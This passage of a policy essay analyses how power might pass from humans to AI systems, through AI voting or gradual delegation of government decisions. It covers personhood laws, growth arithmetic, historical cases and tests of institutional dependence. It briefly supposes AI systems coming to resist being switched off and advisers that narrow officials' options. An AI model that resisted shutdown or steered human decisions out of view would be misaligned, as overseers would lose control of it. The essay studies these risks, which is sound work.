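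North Dakota's sponsor, Cole Christensen, feared instead that elected bodies would lose their role, which a law about personhood does little to prevent. Bloomberg Law's *Conspiracy Theories Give a Boost to State Efforts to Tackle AI* reports that he claimed groups such as the World Economic Forum wanted to "phase out" Congress and the state legislatures, and notes that conspiracy theorists often target the forum.

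More recent sponsors have had AI itself in mind. In Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026), the sponsors cite attempts to run chatbots for public office, companies with AI chief executives, and the suicides of people attached to AI companions. According to SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood*, Oklahoma's sponsor, Cody Maynard, told reporters that AI should have no more rights than a hammer. Ohio's sponsor argued that only humans are made in God's image.

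California has come closest to legislating on AI systems' political rights. Under a law signed on September 30, AI systems do not count as members of the public who may request government records, take part in official meetings or comment on proposed regulations (GovBuddy, *SB 1159*, 2026). The legislature feared that automated systems could flood agencies with records requests and comments, drowning out people. It cited AI-generated objections to building plans in the United Kingdom. Individuals may still use AI to write their own comments if they send roughly as many as a person ordinarily would.

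LegiScan's *CA SB1159* shows that both chambers in California passed the law without a vote against. In Idaho and Utah, most Republicans had voted for exclusion and most Democrats against it. The Kentucky bill that James reported on also came from a Democrat. Opposition to AI personhood has therefore spread beyond the party that started it, which makes early enfranchisement in the United States look less likely.

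Critics think the states are acting too soon. In a guest commentary for AI Frontiers, Lucius Caviola and Heather Alexander of the Laboratory for the Future of Citizenship argue that legislators cannot settle a scientific dispute about consciousness by statute, and that a limited legal status might one day help courts hold AI agents responsible for harm. They accept that a company could create huge numbers of digital voters, but would address this with a narrower ban on AI voting. They even suggest that voting might teach AI systems human norms of civic duty, though this benefit is speculative and must be weighed against the risk of a permanent AI majority.

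The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* criticizes exclusion laws for having no expiration date and not requiring legislators to look at new evidence. It proposes that such laws lapse after ten years unless legislators renew them, or that a major scientific report trigger a review. It also warns that the laws could discourage research on AI consciousness. In 1996, Congress barred a federal health agency from using certain funds to promote gun control. Research on gun violence remained legal, but its funding fell by 96%. If exclusion laws had the same effect on research into AI consciousness, the public would lose one source of early warning.

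The critics have a stronger case against declaring AI systems non-conscious than against denying them the vote. AI Frontiers acknowledges that current systems already lack legal rights and probably should not be legal persons yet, so a ban does little harm for now. Exclusion laws also create a new warning sign, because a legislature would have to repeal or amend them in public before giving AI systems rights. A court could also strike down such a law. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal rights group, challenged Utah's law in January 2025, but Liebman reports that a judge dismissed the case that May.

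### From candidacy to the vote

Attempts to put chatbots on ballots are easy to see, but they have happened where no AI system is close to voting, so they are poor evidence of what will follow. An official register of individual AI systems might be a better sign, since an electoral roll would need a way to count them. But a government could want such a register simply to decide who pays when an AI system causes harm.

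A serious bill to let AI systems vote would be the most reliable warning sign of a transfer by election. Opponents might have years to campaign against it if it required a constitutional amendment, but only months if an ordinary majority could pass it just before an election.

### Decisions people hand to chatbots

Delegation begins with small decisions that leave few public records. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of it in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, an AI assistant made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked at the time. They used a privacy-preserving tool to rate whether Claude could be giving users false beliefs, making value judgements for them, or taking over actions that ought to reflect their own values. They mostly measured the potential for these harms, because a transcript seldom shows what someone did afterwards.

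The most common severe problem was the potential for false beliefs, which appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. About one in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability in the user. Problems were more frequent in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health. Some users asked for word-for-word romantic messages over 50 or more exchanges and seemed to send them almost unchanged. Others treated the assistant as an authority and asked its permission for basic decisions.

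Among conversations with user feedback, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues cannot say why, though different people may have begun leaving feedback. Users also gave these cases a thumbs-up more often than average. High satisfaction with an AI adviser is therefore weak evidence that people still make their own decisions, and the same might be true of ministers.

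To protect privacy, Sharma and colleagues examined single conversations, so they asked whether people understand their situation and act on their own values within it. The study does not measure who holds power in a state, and they do not claim that it does. By its standard, a prisoner can be empowered, and so could a citizen whose work and taxes the state no longer needed. Losing a skill counts as disempowerment in the study only if people need that skill to see the world accurately or to judge and act by their values. But a ministry that loses the skill of writing pension plans may lose control of pensions as a result.

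The rates in the study could therefore rise or fall regardless of how much governments delegate. Sharma and colleagues suggest one connection, however. Before AI systems compete with people directly, people who work with AI may outcompete those who don't. If their joint work reflects the AI's output more than the person's values, important institutions could drift away from what people want even while humans still fill every post.

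In one of the study's examples, someone who wants to save a forest is short of time and asks an AI system to draft a public comment, which misstates their position. California's new law would allow the comment because a real person sent it, and sent only one.

### AI in the writing of laws

Legislators' use of AI is closer to state power. NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used to write* (2026) describes several American cases. Ro Khanna, a member of Congress, and Clyde Vanel, a New York state legislator, said in 2023 that they had used AI to draft legislation. In 2024, Arizona legislator Alexander Kolodin used ChatGPT for part of a bill on political deepfakes. FiscalNote, a company with government clients, sells a tool that helps draft bills and predicts whether they will pass.

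All three politicians disclosed what they had done. The number of known cases therefore depends as much on politicians' candour as on how much they delegate, and it could fall simply because they stopped mentioning it. In October 2026, South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, faced a public backlash for citing Google's Gemini in support of his view on who should attend cabinet meetings, which gave politicians a reason to keep quiet.

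Maggy Krell, a Democrat in the California Assembly, wants a constitutional amendment that would invalidate any law if AI had replaced human judgement in making it. Legislators could still use AI for research, comparison and summaries. Two-thirds of each chamber and then the state's voters would have to approve the amendment. Krell did not explain how anyone would establish that AI had replaced human judgement. Ryan Calo, who wrote about the Copy or Vote Paradox, told NPR that such a rule needs to be precise about who may not use what.

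Signs of delegation present the same difficulty. Software that detects AI-written text would flag a bill that AI wrote up even if a legislator had made every choice in it, but would miss a bill that a legislator personally wrote to carry out a policy an AI system had chosen. Legislators already introduce bills that staff or lobbyists have written. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, worries that legislators could begin to abdicate to AI tools, but also thinks AI might reduce mistakes and prejudice in lawmaking.

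Calo also worries that legislators who rely on AI from the start may never learn how to write a law. This lack of skill would be a better warning sign, and a parliament could test for it by asking members and their staff to explain and amend a bill without AI help. If few could do it, that would be worrying whether a person or an AI had written the bill.

Krell's proposal would also fill a gap in the law that California passed in September. That law restricts AI systems that contact the government from outside, but an agency may still use AI to read public comments and write regulations. Krell's amendment would restrict AI inside the legislature, though not necessarily in the agencies.

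### Measuring delegation inside institutions

Governments could collect better evidence by testing their own institutions. Most of the measures proposed below would need only records that agencies already keep or exercises they could run in a few days.

| Measure | Worrying result | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| How often officials overrule AI advice | The rate falls towards zero | The advice has improved |
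| How many deliberately planted errors officials catch | They catch fewer each year | The planted errors have become harder to spot |
| How much essential work an agency completes with its AI systems switched off | Payments or inspections stop | The agency was short of staff that week |
| How many staff can do the work unaided, and how long it takes to train more | Numbers fall while training takes as long as before | The agency has handed some of its duties to another |
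| How much policy changes after a new party wins office | Ministers keep ending up close to the old policy | Debt, courts or coalition partners limit them |
| What share of state revenue comes from taxes on human work | It falls for many years | The population is ageing, or parliament has changed the tax system |

The rate at which officials overrule AI is the easiest of these signs to collect, but it is one of the hardest to interpret because it depends on both the quality of the advice and how well officials judge it. Let *e* be the share of AI advice that is wrong, *d* the share of wrong advice that officials catch, and *f* the share of good advice that they reject by mistake. They then overrule *ed* + (1 − *e*)*f* of all advice. If they never reject good advice, a rate of 5% could mean that 10% of the advice is wrong and they catch half of it, or that half is wrong and they catch only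 10%.

Planting errors in the advice separates these cases, because the tester knows which advice is wrong and can measure *d* directly. Airports do something similar when they insert fake images of weapons into luggage scans. The method works best for plain mistakes, such as a wrong tax rate. It would miss the problem in the pension story, where the AI adviser offered only options close to the old policy. To test for that, someone could remove an obvious option from the adviser's list and see whether anyone in the department asks for it.

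Staff numbers give a rough estimate of lead time. Suppose a pension office has 400 people who could run it without AI, and needs at least 200. If 40 leave each year and the office trains only 10, it will drop below 200 in just under seven years. If training takes four years, the office has to start training many more people within about two years and eight months. It would still have about 320 qualified staff at that point, so managers might see no reason to hurry.

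Most of this evidence would stay inside the agencies. An agency that did badly would have little reason to publish the results, so outsiders might learn about its dependence only when a system failed. Tax figures are already public, and outsiders can use them to judge what the state needs from its people, but not whether ministers can still direct the AI systems.

### How the two sets of signs compare

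The electoral route gives clearer signs. A personhood ruling, the repeal of an exclusion law and a bill on AI voting would all be dated public acts, and the bill would rarely be a false alarm. Signs of delegation appear earlier, and some are visible now, but none of them marks the point at which people lose control. People can also keep firm control while using AI heavily, if officials can still set the goals, catch mistakes and do without the system when necessary.

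Several warning signs apply to both routes. A rapid increase in AI systems doing paid work would reduce the state's need for human workers and create a population that might later claim the vote. Companies run by AI could accumulate property without a change in the law, and use it to influence elections or make governments depend on them. People who grow attached to an AI system may hand it more decisions and want it to have rights, though Sharma and colleagues did not study whether people who defer to Claude support AI rights.

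The warning signs would be hardest to interpret if legislators used AI to draft a law on the legal status of AI systems. The debate and final vote would be public, but it might be unclear how much of the decision the legislators had made themselves.

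## How fast each transfer could happen

The faster a transfer happens, the less lead time a warning sign gives. Nobody has measured the speed of either transfer, but simple arithmetic shows which assumptions matter most. The first three examples below use invented figures and are not forecasts.

### Copying

Suppose a country has 240 million human voters and 1 million AI voters, and the number of AI voters doubles at a steady rate. The time until the two groups are equal is:

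time to parity = doubling time × log₂(human voters / AI voters)

The ratio here is 240, and log₂ 240 is about 7.9, so the AI voters need about 7.9 doublings. That takes about four years if they double every six months and about eight months if they double every month.

The doubling time matters far more than the starting number. If the country began with only 10,000 AI voters, a hundredth as many, and their number doubled every six months, they would still reach parity in just over seven years.

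The formula assumes that each copy of a system gets its own vote. If all the copies share one vote, copying adds no votes.

### Deciding a close election

AI voters could decide an election long before they equal human voters in number. Suppose humans split 52 to 48. The losing side is 4 votes behind for every 100 human votes, so just over 4 AI votes per 100, all cast for that side, would change the result. If all 240 million humans vote, that comes to a little over 9.6 million AI votes. Starting from 1 million and doubling every six months, AI voters would reach that number in about 20 months, when they would make up about 4% of the electorate.

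Some disagreement among the AI voters would delay this only slightly. If three-quarters of them backed the losing side and a quarter backed the winning side, they would need just over 8 votes per 100 human votes, which takes one more doubling. But if they split 51 to 49, they would need more than 200.

AI voters who decide which human party wins would still not be governing. That party would get most of its votes from humans and could lose them by favouring AI voters too openly. Humans might also react to a visible AI bloc by uniting against the party it supports. If they voted 60 to 40 against that party, the bloc would need just over 20 votes per 100 human votes to make it win.

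### Handing over decisions

In the third example, humans start out making every decision, and each year 15% of the decisions they still make pass to AI. After *n* years, the human share is 0.85ⁿ. It is 52% after four years, 44% after five and 20% after ten. The share drops below half a few months into the fifth year, but no event marks the change. It falls by 15 percentage points in the first year and by only about 3.5 in the tenth.

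This calculation counts every decision equally, whether it concerns a late tax form or a declaration of war. Humans could make only a fifth of decisions and still hold most of the power if they kept the most important ones. They could also make four-fifths of decisions and have little control if AI systems chose the options they saw, as the pension minister's adviser did. Changes in the human share therefore measure how fast work passes to AI systems, but power may pass to them at a different speed.

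### Limits from hardware

As Shulman and Bostrom note, digital minds can multiply quickly only while there is hardware to run them. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run AI models of a fixed size grows about 3.4 times a year, or doubles in just under seven months. If AI voters multiplied at that rate, they would reach parity in the first example in about four and a half years.

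*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a faster figure. It calculates that the number of AI systems with a given level of ability could grow about 25-fold a year, because the hardware for running them grows 2.5-fold and the cost of running each one falls to a tenth. Parity would then take about 20 months. But much of the fall in cost comes from smaller models that do the work of larger ones. If an owner replaced an AI voter with a smaller model, it might no longer be the same voter.

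If the number of AI voters doubled every month, it would grow more than 4,000-fold in a year, which chip factories could not support. Monthly doubling could still happen briefly if owners moved existing chips from other work. A million AI voters that used 1% of the world's chips could double six times before running out of chips.

Epoch AI's estimates suggest that millions of AI systems could run at once today. It studied Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. It estimated that if they all ran Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open model, they could produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens (short pieces of text) per second. Epoch AI assumed that each user expects at least 35 tokens per second, which gives between 14 million and 570 million simultaneous conversations. The low figure is for conversations that require the model to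 process a very long text, and an AI voter with years of memories would probably be closer to it. Even 14 million is more than the bloc needed in the second example.

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* compared how much text OpenAI's models produced in a day with how much a person would need to think through, or a model would need to produce, to do a day's work. It estimated that OpenAI had enough hardware in 2025 for about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million, counting only tasks that AI could already do. Dividing the same computing power by that of a human brain gives only about 100,000, which may better estimate how many brain emulations the hardware could run.

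Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* puts OpenAI's share of the world's AI computing power at 10% to 15%. If everyone else used their chips in the same way, there would be roughly 47 to 70 million digital workers worldwide.

### Why an instance is not a voter

These figures count running software, and nobody has shown that any of it has interests that matter morally. Even if some of it did, officials would still have to decide what counts as one copy. Epoch AI calculates that a rack of 72 Blackwell chips runs most efficiently with about 870 users at once. An official could count that rack as one model, 72 chips or 870 conversations.

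*Where is the Mind?* (2026) reviews the philosopher David Chalmers's options for what to count as one AI. A model is an abstract object that does not change during a conversation. A physical instance, meaning a model running on particular hardware, may not last through a conversation, because several machines may handle different parts of it. Chalmers prefers to count threads, each of which follows one conversation even if the hardware or the model changes partway through. But if threads could vote, a person who opened ten chats would create ten possible voters, most of which would exist for a few minutes.

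*How to Count AIs* suggests counting AIs by looking for coherent bundles of beliefs and desires. It imagines an AI agent that starts seventeen instances of itself to work on a computer network, and asks whether they are one agent or seventeen. This is hard to check because researchers understand little of what happens inside these systems and have to judge their beliefs from their behaviour. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) notes that measuring total computation avoids the problem. That may be enough for an estimate, but not for an electoral roll, which has to list individuals.

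There could also be more digital voters than instances running at any one time. An owner could pause a digital mind for most of the year, and it could keep its right to vote, as people do while they are asleep. At $10 per million tokens, a price Epoch AI used for OpenAI's GPT-5 model, producing 35 tokens per second costs about $11,000 a year, or $30 a day. A sponsor could therefore run 9.6 million voters on polling day for about $290 million, compared with more than $100 billion to run them all year. A rule on how long a system must have been running before it may vote could limit the number of voters as much as the supply of chips does.

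### Election calendars

AI voters can change a government only at an election, however fast they multiply. Americans elect the House of Representatives every two years. If AI voters doubled every six months, their number would grow 16-fold between elections. They could go from 2% of the electorate at one election to 25% at the next and 84% at the third.

In the United Kingdom, up to five years can pass between general elections, long enough for the number of AI voters to double ten times. In that time, AIs could go from one in a thousand voters to just over half of the electorate. A longer gap keeps the existing government in office longer but makes the eventual change larger.

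Staggered terms slow a new majority. About a third of US Senate seats are up for election every two years, so a bloc that began with no seats and won every contest would hold about a third of the Senate after one election and two-thirds after the next. Federal judges appointed by earlier presidents would remain even longer.

These timetables would not speed up if technology did. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade, while many institutions kept their existing schedules. A president's four-year term would then span as much technological change as forty years did before.

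### The time it takes to extend the vote

AI systems would first need the right to vote, and winning it could take much longer than copying. Americans began calling for women's suffrage in the 1840s, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center. Few of the early campaigners lived to see the 19th Amendment ratified. A member of Congress first introduced it in 1878, and the states ratified it 42 years later, in August 1920, according to the National Archives' *19th Amendment at 100* (2020).

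The states ratified the amendment that lowered the voting age from 21 to 18 faster than any other, but the campaign for it had begun decades earlier. The Reagan Library traces the campaign to the Second World War, when the government began drafting 18-year-olds who could not vote. President Eisenhower endorsed the change in 1954. In 1970 Congress tried to make it by ordinary law, but the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could set the voting age only for federal elections. In March 1971 the amendment passed the Senate unanimously and the House by 401 votes to 19, according to the University of Washington. The states ratified it in 100 days, according to DocsTeach, an educational website of the National Archives.

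Both campaigns therefore spent decades persuading people, but the formal steps at the end were quick. The Senate and the states took less than 15 months to approve women's suffrage after the House passed the amendment in May 1919. If a campaign for AI voting followed this pattern, its opponents would know about it for a long time but might have only months to stop it once it began to succeed.

Countries that can change the franchise by ordinary law may move faster. According to Full Fact's *Is the government delivering on its pledge to give 16 and 17-year-olds*, Britain's governing party promised votes at 16 in its 2024 manifesto and introduced a bill in February 2026. The next general election must be held by August 2029, so the process could take about five years from manifesto to election. The bill is not yet law, and amendments listed in UK Parliament's *Representation of the People Bill*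 (2026) would keep the voting age at 18 for elections to the House of Commons, or require a referendum on the change within two years.

British officials know roughly how many new voters to expect, because everyone who will be 16 by August 2029 is already at school. The bill would also let them register from the age of 14, according to the UK government's *Votes at 16* (2026). A parliament that spent five years giving AI systems the vote would not know even roughly how many to expect. If 10,000 systems qualified when it began and their number doubled every six months, about 10 million would qualify by the first election. Slow legislation could therefore add far more AI voters at once.

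### How quickly governments adopt AI

Delegation does not have to wait for an election, and it needs far less hardware. Epoch AI estimates that Meta employees each used around 1 million output tokens a day. A million officials who used AI that heavily would need about 12 million tokens per second, or roughly 2% of Epoch AI's lowest estimate for the Blackwell chips. Running 240 million AI voters continuously would take 8.4 billion tokens per second, about 700 times as much.

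Governments have adopted AI fastest in routine work. The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) reports that between 2023 and 2025 the share of member countries using AI in internal processes rose from 70% to 86%, and the share using it in public services rose from 67% to 75%. The share using it in policymaking rose only from 33% to 36% (from 11 countries to 13). The 2025 survey covered three more countries than the 2023 survey, but the United States and Germany did not take part in it.

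These national figures show only whether a government uses AI at all, so they can miss large changes in a single service. Iceland counts as one country using AI in public services, but its chatbot Askur already handles 90% of citizens' correspondence with the government's central website. Answering questions about government services still involves much less control than deciding what those services should be.

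American figures show faster growth. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted more than 3,600 uses of AI reported by federal agencies in 2025, 69% more than in 2024 and five times as many as in 2023. Generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images, spread even faster at first. *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the total across 11 agencies rose from 32 such uses in 2023 to 282 in 2024.

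Counting uses is a crude way to measure delegation. Agencies report their own uses, and the reporting rules have changed. NASA went from 18 reported uses to 425 in one year, which accounts for more than a quarter of the whole government's increase, according to FedScoop. Nearly 60% of the uses with known status were still pilots or had not started. Uses that could serve as the main basis for important decisions numbered 445, up 27% from 351 in a similar category the year before, while total uses grew much faster.

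Surveys of workers avoid some of these problems. Makridis, in *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector*, reports Gallup surveys showing that the share of American public employees using AI at least a few times a year rose from 17% in mid-2023 to 43% in late 2025. The share who used it less often or never fell from 83% to 57%, a decline of about 14% a year. That is close to the 15% in the third example, but using AI, for instance to shorten an email, does not necessarily mean handing over a decision. Only 21% used AI several times a week or more.

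### The shapes of the two paths

The table below puts the first and third examples side by side, with AI voters doubling every six months.

| Years from the start | Human share of the electorate | Human share of decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.6% | 100% |
| 1 | 98% | 85% |
| 2 | 94% | 72% |
| 3 | 79% | 61% |
| 4 | 48% | 52% |
| 5 | 19% | 44% |

Humans lose their majority of votes and their majority of decisions within about four months of each other, but the two shares fall at different times. After two years humans still have 94% of the votes, and a government might reasonably conclude that AI voters were a minor issue. Over the next three years, the human share of votes falls by 75 percentage points. The human share of decisions falls most at the beginning, when people still make most decisions and have the least reason to worry.

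Political control would change more abruptly than the voting column suggests, because it depends on who wins on election day. If parliament gave all the AI systems the vote only in the fourth year, humans would have every vote until then and fewer than half at the next election.

Delegation could also happen less steadily than the table suggests. In *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, Will (2026) reported that Rudolf Rojas, an IT manager at the US Department of Agriculture, said the department no longer had the resources after cutbacks to keep a person involved in AI tasks. He wanted AI agents to do the work and report back, though with minimal privileges and constant monitoring. An adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, speaking at the same event, still favoured human involvement. If other departments follow Rojas, the speed of delegation may depend on budgets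 as much as on what AI can do, and a single round of job cuts could lead a department to delegate as many decisions at once as it would otherwise have delegated over several years.

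## Where each transfer could be stopped or reversed

Before AI systems could win an election, someone would have to create minds with a plausible claim to the vote. A state would then normally have to recognise them as persons, make them citizens and add them to the electoral roll. The number of AI votes would then depend on limits on copying and on the rule for counting copies. People could stop the electoral route at any of these steps. Delegation has no such sequence, so people would have to limit it separately in many offices.

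### Gates before the vote

A country could refuse to create such minds at all. This would wrong nobody who already exists, whereas stopping the transfer at any later point might deny something to a being that deserves it. Shulman and Bostrom discuss a similar argument by the philosopher Nicholas Agar, who thinks humans have a reason not to create beings whose claims to resources would outweigh human claims. But people who think it valuable to create good new lives would see the refusal as an enormous loss.

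A ban would be easiest to obey if developers could create such minds only on purpose, as Howells-Whitaker and Lazar expect. But a desire for independence might also emerge by accident, because AI systems that protect themselves could be better at reaching long-term goals. Some customers will also want these minds. For example, an emulation of a dead parent would not be convincing if it did not care whether anyone switched it off.

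Denying AI systems legal personhood is a less reliable safeguard. A law can exclude them from personhood, but legislators may want them to have some legal rights for commercial reasons. Without such a law, a court could recognise an AI system as a person while settling a dispute over wages or a contract.

Even then, citizenship requirements would keep AI systems off most electoral rolls, though not all. New Zealand lets permanent residents vote in national elections, and a few towns in Delaware let companies vote.

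The most dependable place to stop a transfer is the decision to give AI systems the vote, because legislators normally have to make it deliberately and in public. A country can also refuse them the vote whatever its neighbours do.

### Limits on copies and on votes

If legislators gave AI systems the vote, they could still limit the number of AI voters. Shulman and Bostrom judge limits on copying, like voting rules for copies, by whether humans would accept the same rules for themselves. They expect that societies would restrict human reproduction if anyone could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, since some parents would otherwise have far more children than they could support. A government might issue a fixed number of reproduction permits, or require parents to deposit enough money to meet each child's needs.

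Permits could slow the electoral route a great deal. In the earlier example of 40 million human voters and 2 million AI voters, AI voters would equal human voters in number after about four years and four months if they doubled every year. If permits held growth to 3% a year, it would take about a century.

The main weakness of permits is that they restrict a freedom most humans regard as basic. They would also be hard to enforce, because copying software is quick and leaves little for an inspector to see. A quota set by ordinary legislation would last only as long as legislators supported it, and AI voters could elect replacements who wanted to raise it. Deposits would protect the welfare budget better than they would protect the electorate. Digital minds may be cheap to support, in which case the deposits would be small and a rich sponsor could pay millions of them.

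Vote-sharing allows copying but removes the political gain from it, because a voter and all their copies share one vote, however many there are. If a voter made 999 copies, each of the thousand would have a thousandth of a vote. If one of the copies then made nine more, those ten would share its thousandth.

Splitting a vote works for copies of an existing voter, but a company that builds a new mind has no vote to share with it. Denying new minds a vote would exclude them completely, while giving each a full vote would let the company create a million votes by building a million slightly different minds. The rule may also come to seem unjust once copies have lived separate lives. Each of a thousand copies would still have a thousandth of a vote, while a human child gets a full vote at 18 and her parents keep theirs.

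Lucius Caviola has suggested that humans and digital minds could govern separate territories. In one version, humans would control Earth and digital minds would control the rest of the accessible universe. Digital minds could visit or work in human territory, as foreigners do today, but could not vote there.

The human territory would depend on its neighbours' restraint. Caviola compares this to the United States respecting Canada's borders, but also imagines a small, peaceful country that spends trillions of dollars on each inhabitant while people elsewhere go without. Its neighbours might feel justified in taking some of its resources, and digital minds might think the same about humans. Separate territories would also do little to limit delegation, because humans could still come to rely on AI workers from abroad. A worker who had spent decades in the human territory might reasonably ask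 for a say in its laws.

### A commune that imported voters

Humans have tried to gain political control by adding voters before. Followers of Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh, an Indian spiritual teacher, founded the commune of Rajneeshpuram in Oregon in 1981. According to Pacific University's *Takeovers, Poisonings and the 1984 Election*, dozens of them began moving to the small town of Antelope in 1982. They soon outnumbered the original residents, took control of the town council and renamed the town Rajneesh. Antelope got its old name back only after the commune collapsed.

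The commune's leaders then tried to win control of the county government. In September 1984 they began busing in homeless people from cities across the United States, offering free food and housing. The New Republic's *Bhagwan's Biggest Gamble* reports that the programme cost more than $1 million and that as many as 3,500 people may have been there at its peak. The commune delivered more than 3,000 voter registration cards for the November election. Some of its leaders also arranged for salad bars in the county's largest city to be contaminated with salmonella to test a plan to keep opponents from voting, and more than 700 people fell ill.

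On October 10 the county clerk, Sue Proffitt, stopped registering voters because of "the probability of voter fraud". Oregon's secretary of state, Norma Paulus, then required new applicants to attend a hearing. The Oregon Daily Emerald (1984) reported that applicants had to be adult citizens who had lived in Oregon for 20 days before the election. Officials also had to judge whether each applicant meant to stay in the county afterwards, and Paulus said the courts had not made clear how to do this. At the first hearing, officials accepted 14 of about 200 people. The commune's candidate withdrew three days later, and only 249 of the commune's residents voted.

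The officials could see thousands of people arriving and had almost four weeks to act. It also helped that many of the newcomers disliked the commune and left. But the remedy was crude, because it put every new applicant in the county through a hearing, even those with no connection to the commune.

A similar rule could exclude AI copies that a sponsor started just before an election and planned to delete afterwards. It would not exclude copies that the sponsor kept running, just as residence rules did not stop people who really lived in Antelope from winning control of its council. Copies would also be harder to notice than busloads of strangers, and less likely to quarrel with their sponsor.

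### Companies that vote in Delaware

Delaware already lets some non-human legal persons vote, though humans cast the ballots for them. In the city of Newark, every company that owned property could vote in referendums on borrowing. In June 2018, according to Delaware Public Media, an agent for 31 companies legally voted 31 times. These votes did not change the outcome, since the City of Newark's certified results show that all four proposals passed, the closest by 1,471 votes to 702. The Delaware General Assembly still ended company voting in these referendums with *House Bill 109* (2019), which also limited residents who owned property to one vote each.

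In 2023 the city of Seaford, Delaware, asked the state to let companies, partnerships and trusts vote in its ordinary elections. LegiScan's *DE HB121* (2023) records that the state House voted 22 to 18 for the bill on June 29, short of the two-thirds needed to change a city's charter. The House passed it 35 to 6 the next day. Fox News reported that the Senate declined to take it up. The bill, the Delaware General Assembly's *House Substitute 1 for House Bill 121* (2023), lapsed in a Senate committee when the Assembly's term ended.

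The dispute led the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Delaware to investigate other towns. The ACLU found at least five where such entities could vote in local elections, CoastTV reports. One is Fenwick Island, a beach town that has allowed this since 2008. *In Delaware, corporations can vote in local elections* (Nissenbaum, 2026) reports that about 200 entities can vote there, including a 65-room hotel. They make up one in eight registered voters, according to *Delaware Court Upholds Longstanding Tradition of Corporate Voting in Municipal Elections*, an analysis by the law firm Saul Ewing.

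The ACLU sued the town in *American Civil Liberties Union of Delaware v. The Town of Fenwick Island* and lost in May 2026. The judge reasoned that every eligible human could still vote and that no human's vote counted for less than an entity's (Karsnitz, 2026). An election with 64 million AI voters and 40 million human ones could pass the same test. Karsnitz also noted that the ACLU had not alleged that entities voted as a bloc and usually defeated the candidates humans preferred. If courts required such evidence in a case about AI voters, a challenge could succeed only after humans had begun to lose elections.

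Karsnitz called it frightening and "the stuff of science fiction" for large corporations, or the computer HAL from the film *2001*, to control a small town, but left the policy to legislators. The opinion also cites a 1974 ruling in which Delaware's Supreme Court held that a city burdened the right to vote when it weighted votes by the value of each voter's property. Judges might object for similar reasons to vote-sharing that splits a vote into thousandths.

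Delaware's *House Bill 430* (2026) would allow only natural persons to vote in any election in the state, which would presumably exclude AI systems as well as companies. It passed the General Assembly in June 2026, but the next Assembly must also approve it. The ACLU has appealed in a case on corporations voting, and *Delaware Supreme Court pauses appeal on corporations voting* (Bouthier, 2026) reported in November that the court had put the case on hold.

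The supply of land limits how far anyone can exploit these rules. To cast another vote, the agent in Newark would have needed another company that owned property in the city. If AI systems could vote in their own right, adding voters would take only more hardware, unless legislators tied their votes to something as scarce as land.

In Oregon and Delaware, state officials intervened in local disputes over voters. Oregon officials could overrule a commune that dominated one town, and Delaware legislators could rewrite a city's charter, because most of their own voters lived elsewhere. If AI voters won a national election, the country would have no higher government to turn to.

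### Limiting delegation

Legislators can raise or lower taxes on AI and choose which decisions the law reserves for people, but much of the remaining delegation happens through purchasing. A ministry that buys an AI system can insist on keeping its own records, being able to change suppliers and testing a manual alternative every year. These conditions cost least if the ministry negotiates them before signing the contract. But each ministry decides only for itself, and one that is short of money may drop the conditions to get a lower price.

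Kulveit and colleagues propose laws that require human oversight of critical decisions and limit what AI systems may own. But oversight takes time. If an agency makes a million decisions a year and an official spends 15 minutes on each, it needs about 150 full-time staff. If AI lets the agency make 100 million decisions a year with the same 150 people overseeing them, they have nine seconds for each. The agency would still be following the law, but its officials would make few of the decisions themselves.

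Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps. The more it costs to comply with a limit, the more companies and governments gain by evading it. If only some countries adopt limits, the countries where people have the least influence may end up with the strongest economies. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment, though they think stopgaps could give people time to find one.

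They also suggest taxing AI revenue and spending some of the money on keeping people involved in important work. Irwin and colleagues propose a token tax, which is one way to raise the money. At a rate of 10%, a provider that billed $1 for the use of a model would owe the government 10 cents. The tax would apply only to final consumption, so a chatbot that one business sold to another would be exempt. A bank that replaced its clerks with AI agents might therefore pay little or nothing extra. The tax would also do little to discourage ministries from doing the same, since a ministry would be paying its own government.

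Collecting the tax would also be difficult. Cloud companies would check the token counts AI providers reported against their own records, and tax officials could charge a standard amount when the records were unreliable. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that neither method works well enough yet, so auditors would for now need access to the models. Companies could still avoid the tax by running open models on their own computers. The United States, which has threatened tariffs over other countries' taxes on digital services, might retaliate. Irwin and colleagues suggest that a coalition of countries would be harder to intimidate, and that governments should pass the tax before they lose their reasons to look after citizens. Under their proposal, the tax would take effect only once AI profits were very large, to protect innovation.

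Money from such a tax could pay to keep staff who can do essential work without AI. They would cost a lot in ordinary years and seem unnecessary until a system failed, so a finance minister looking for savings would probably cut them early. They would also need real cases to practise on, since people lose skills they don't use.

### Robodebt

The right to appeal lets people challenge an automated system even when ministers want to keep it. Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that this can work well, but slowly. From 2015, the government looked for welfare overpayments by comparing people's reported earnings with their tax records. Benefits depended on earnings in each fortnight, but the tax records often gave only a yearly total, which the system spread evenly across 26 fortnights.

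For example, someone might earn A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lose the job and claim benefits for the second half. Averaged over the whole year, that income is A$1,000 a fortnight, so the system would treat this person as having worked while claiming. The claimant then had to prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. Staff had previously checked about 20,000 cases a year, but at its height the automated system sent about that many letters every week.

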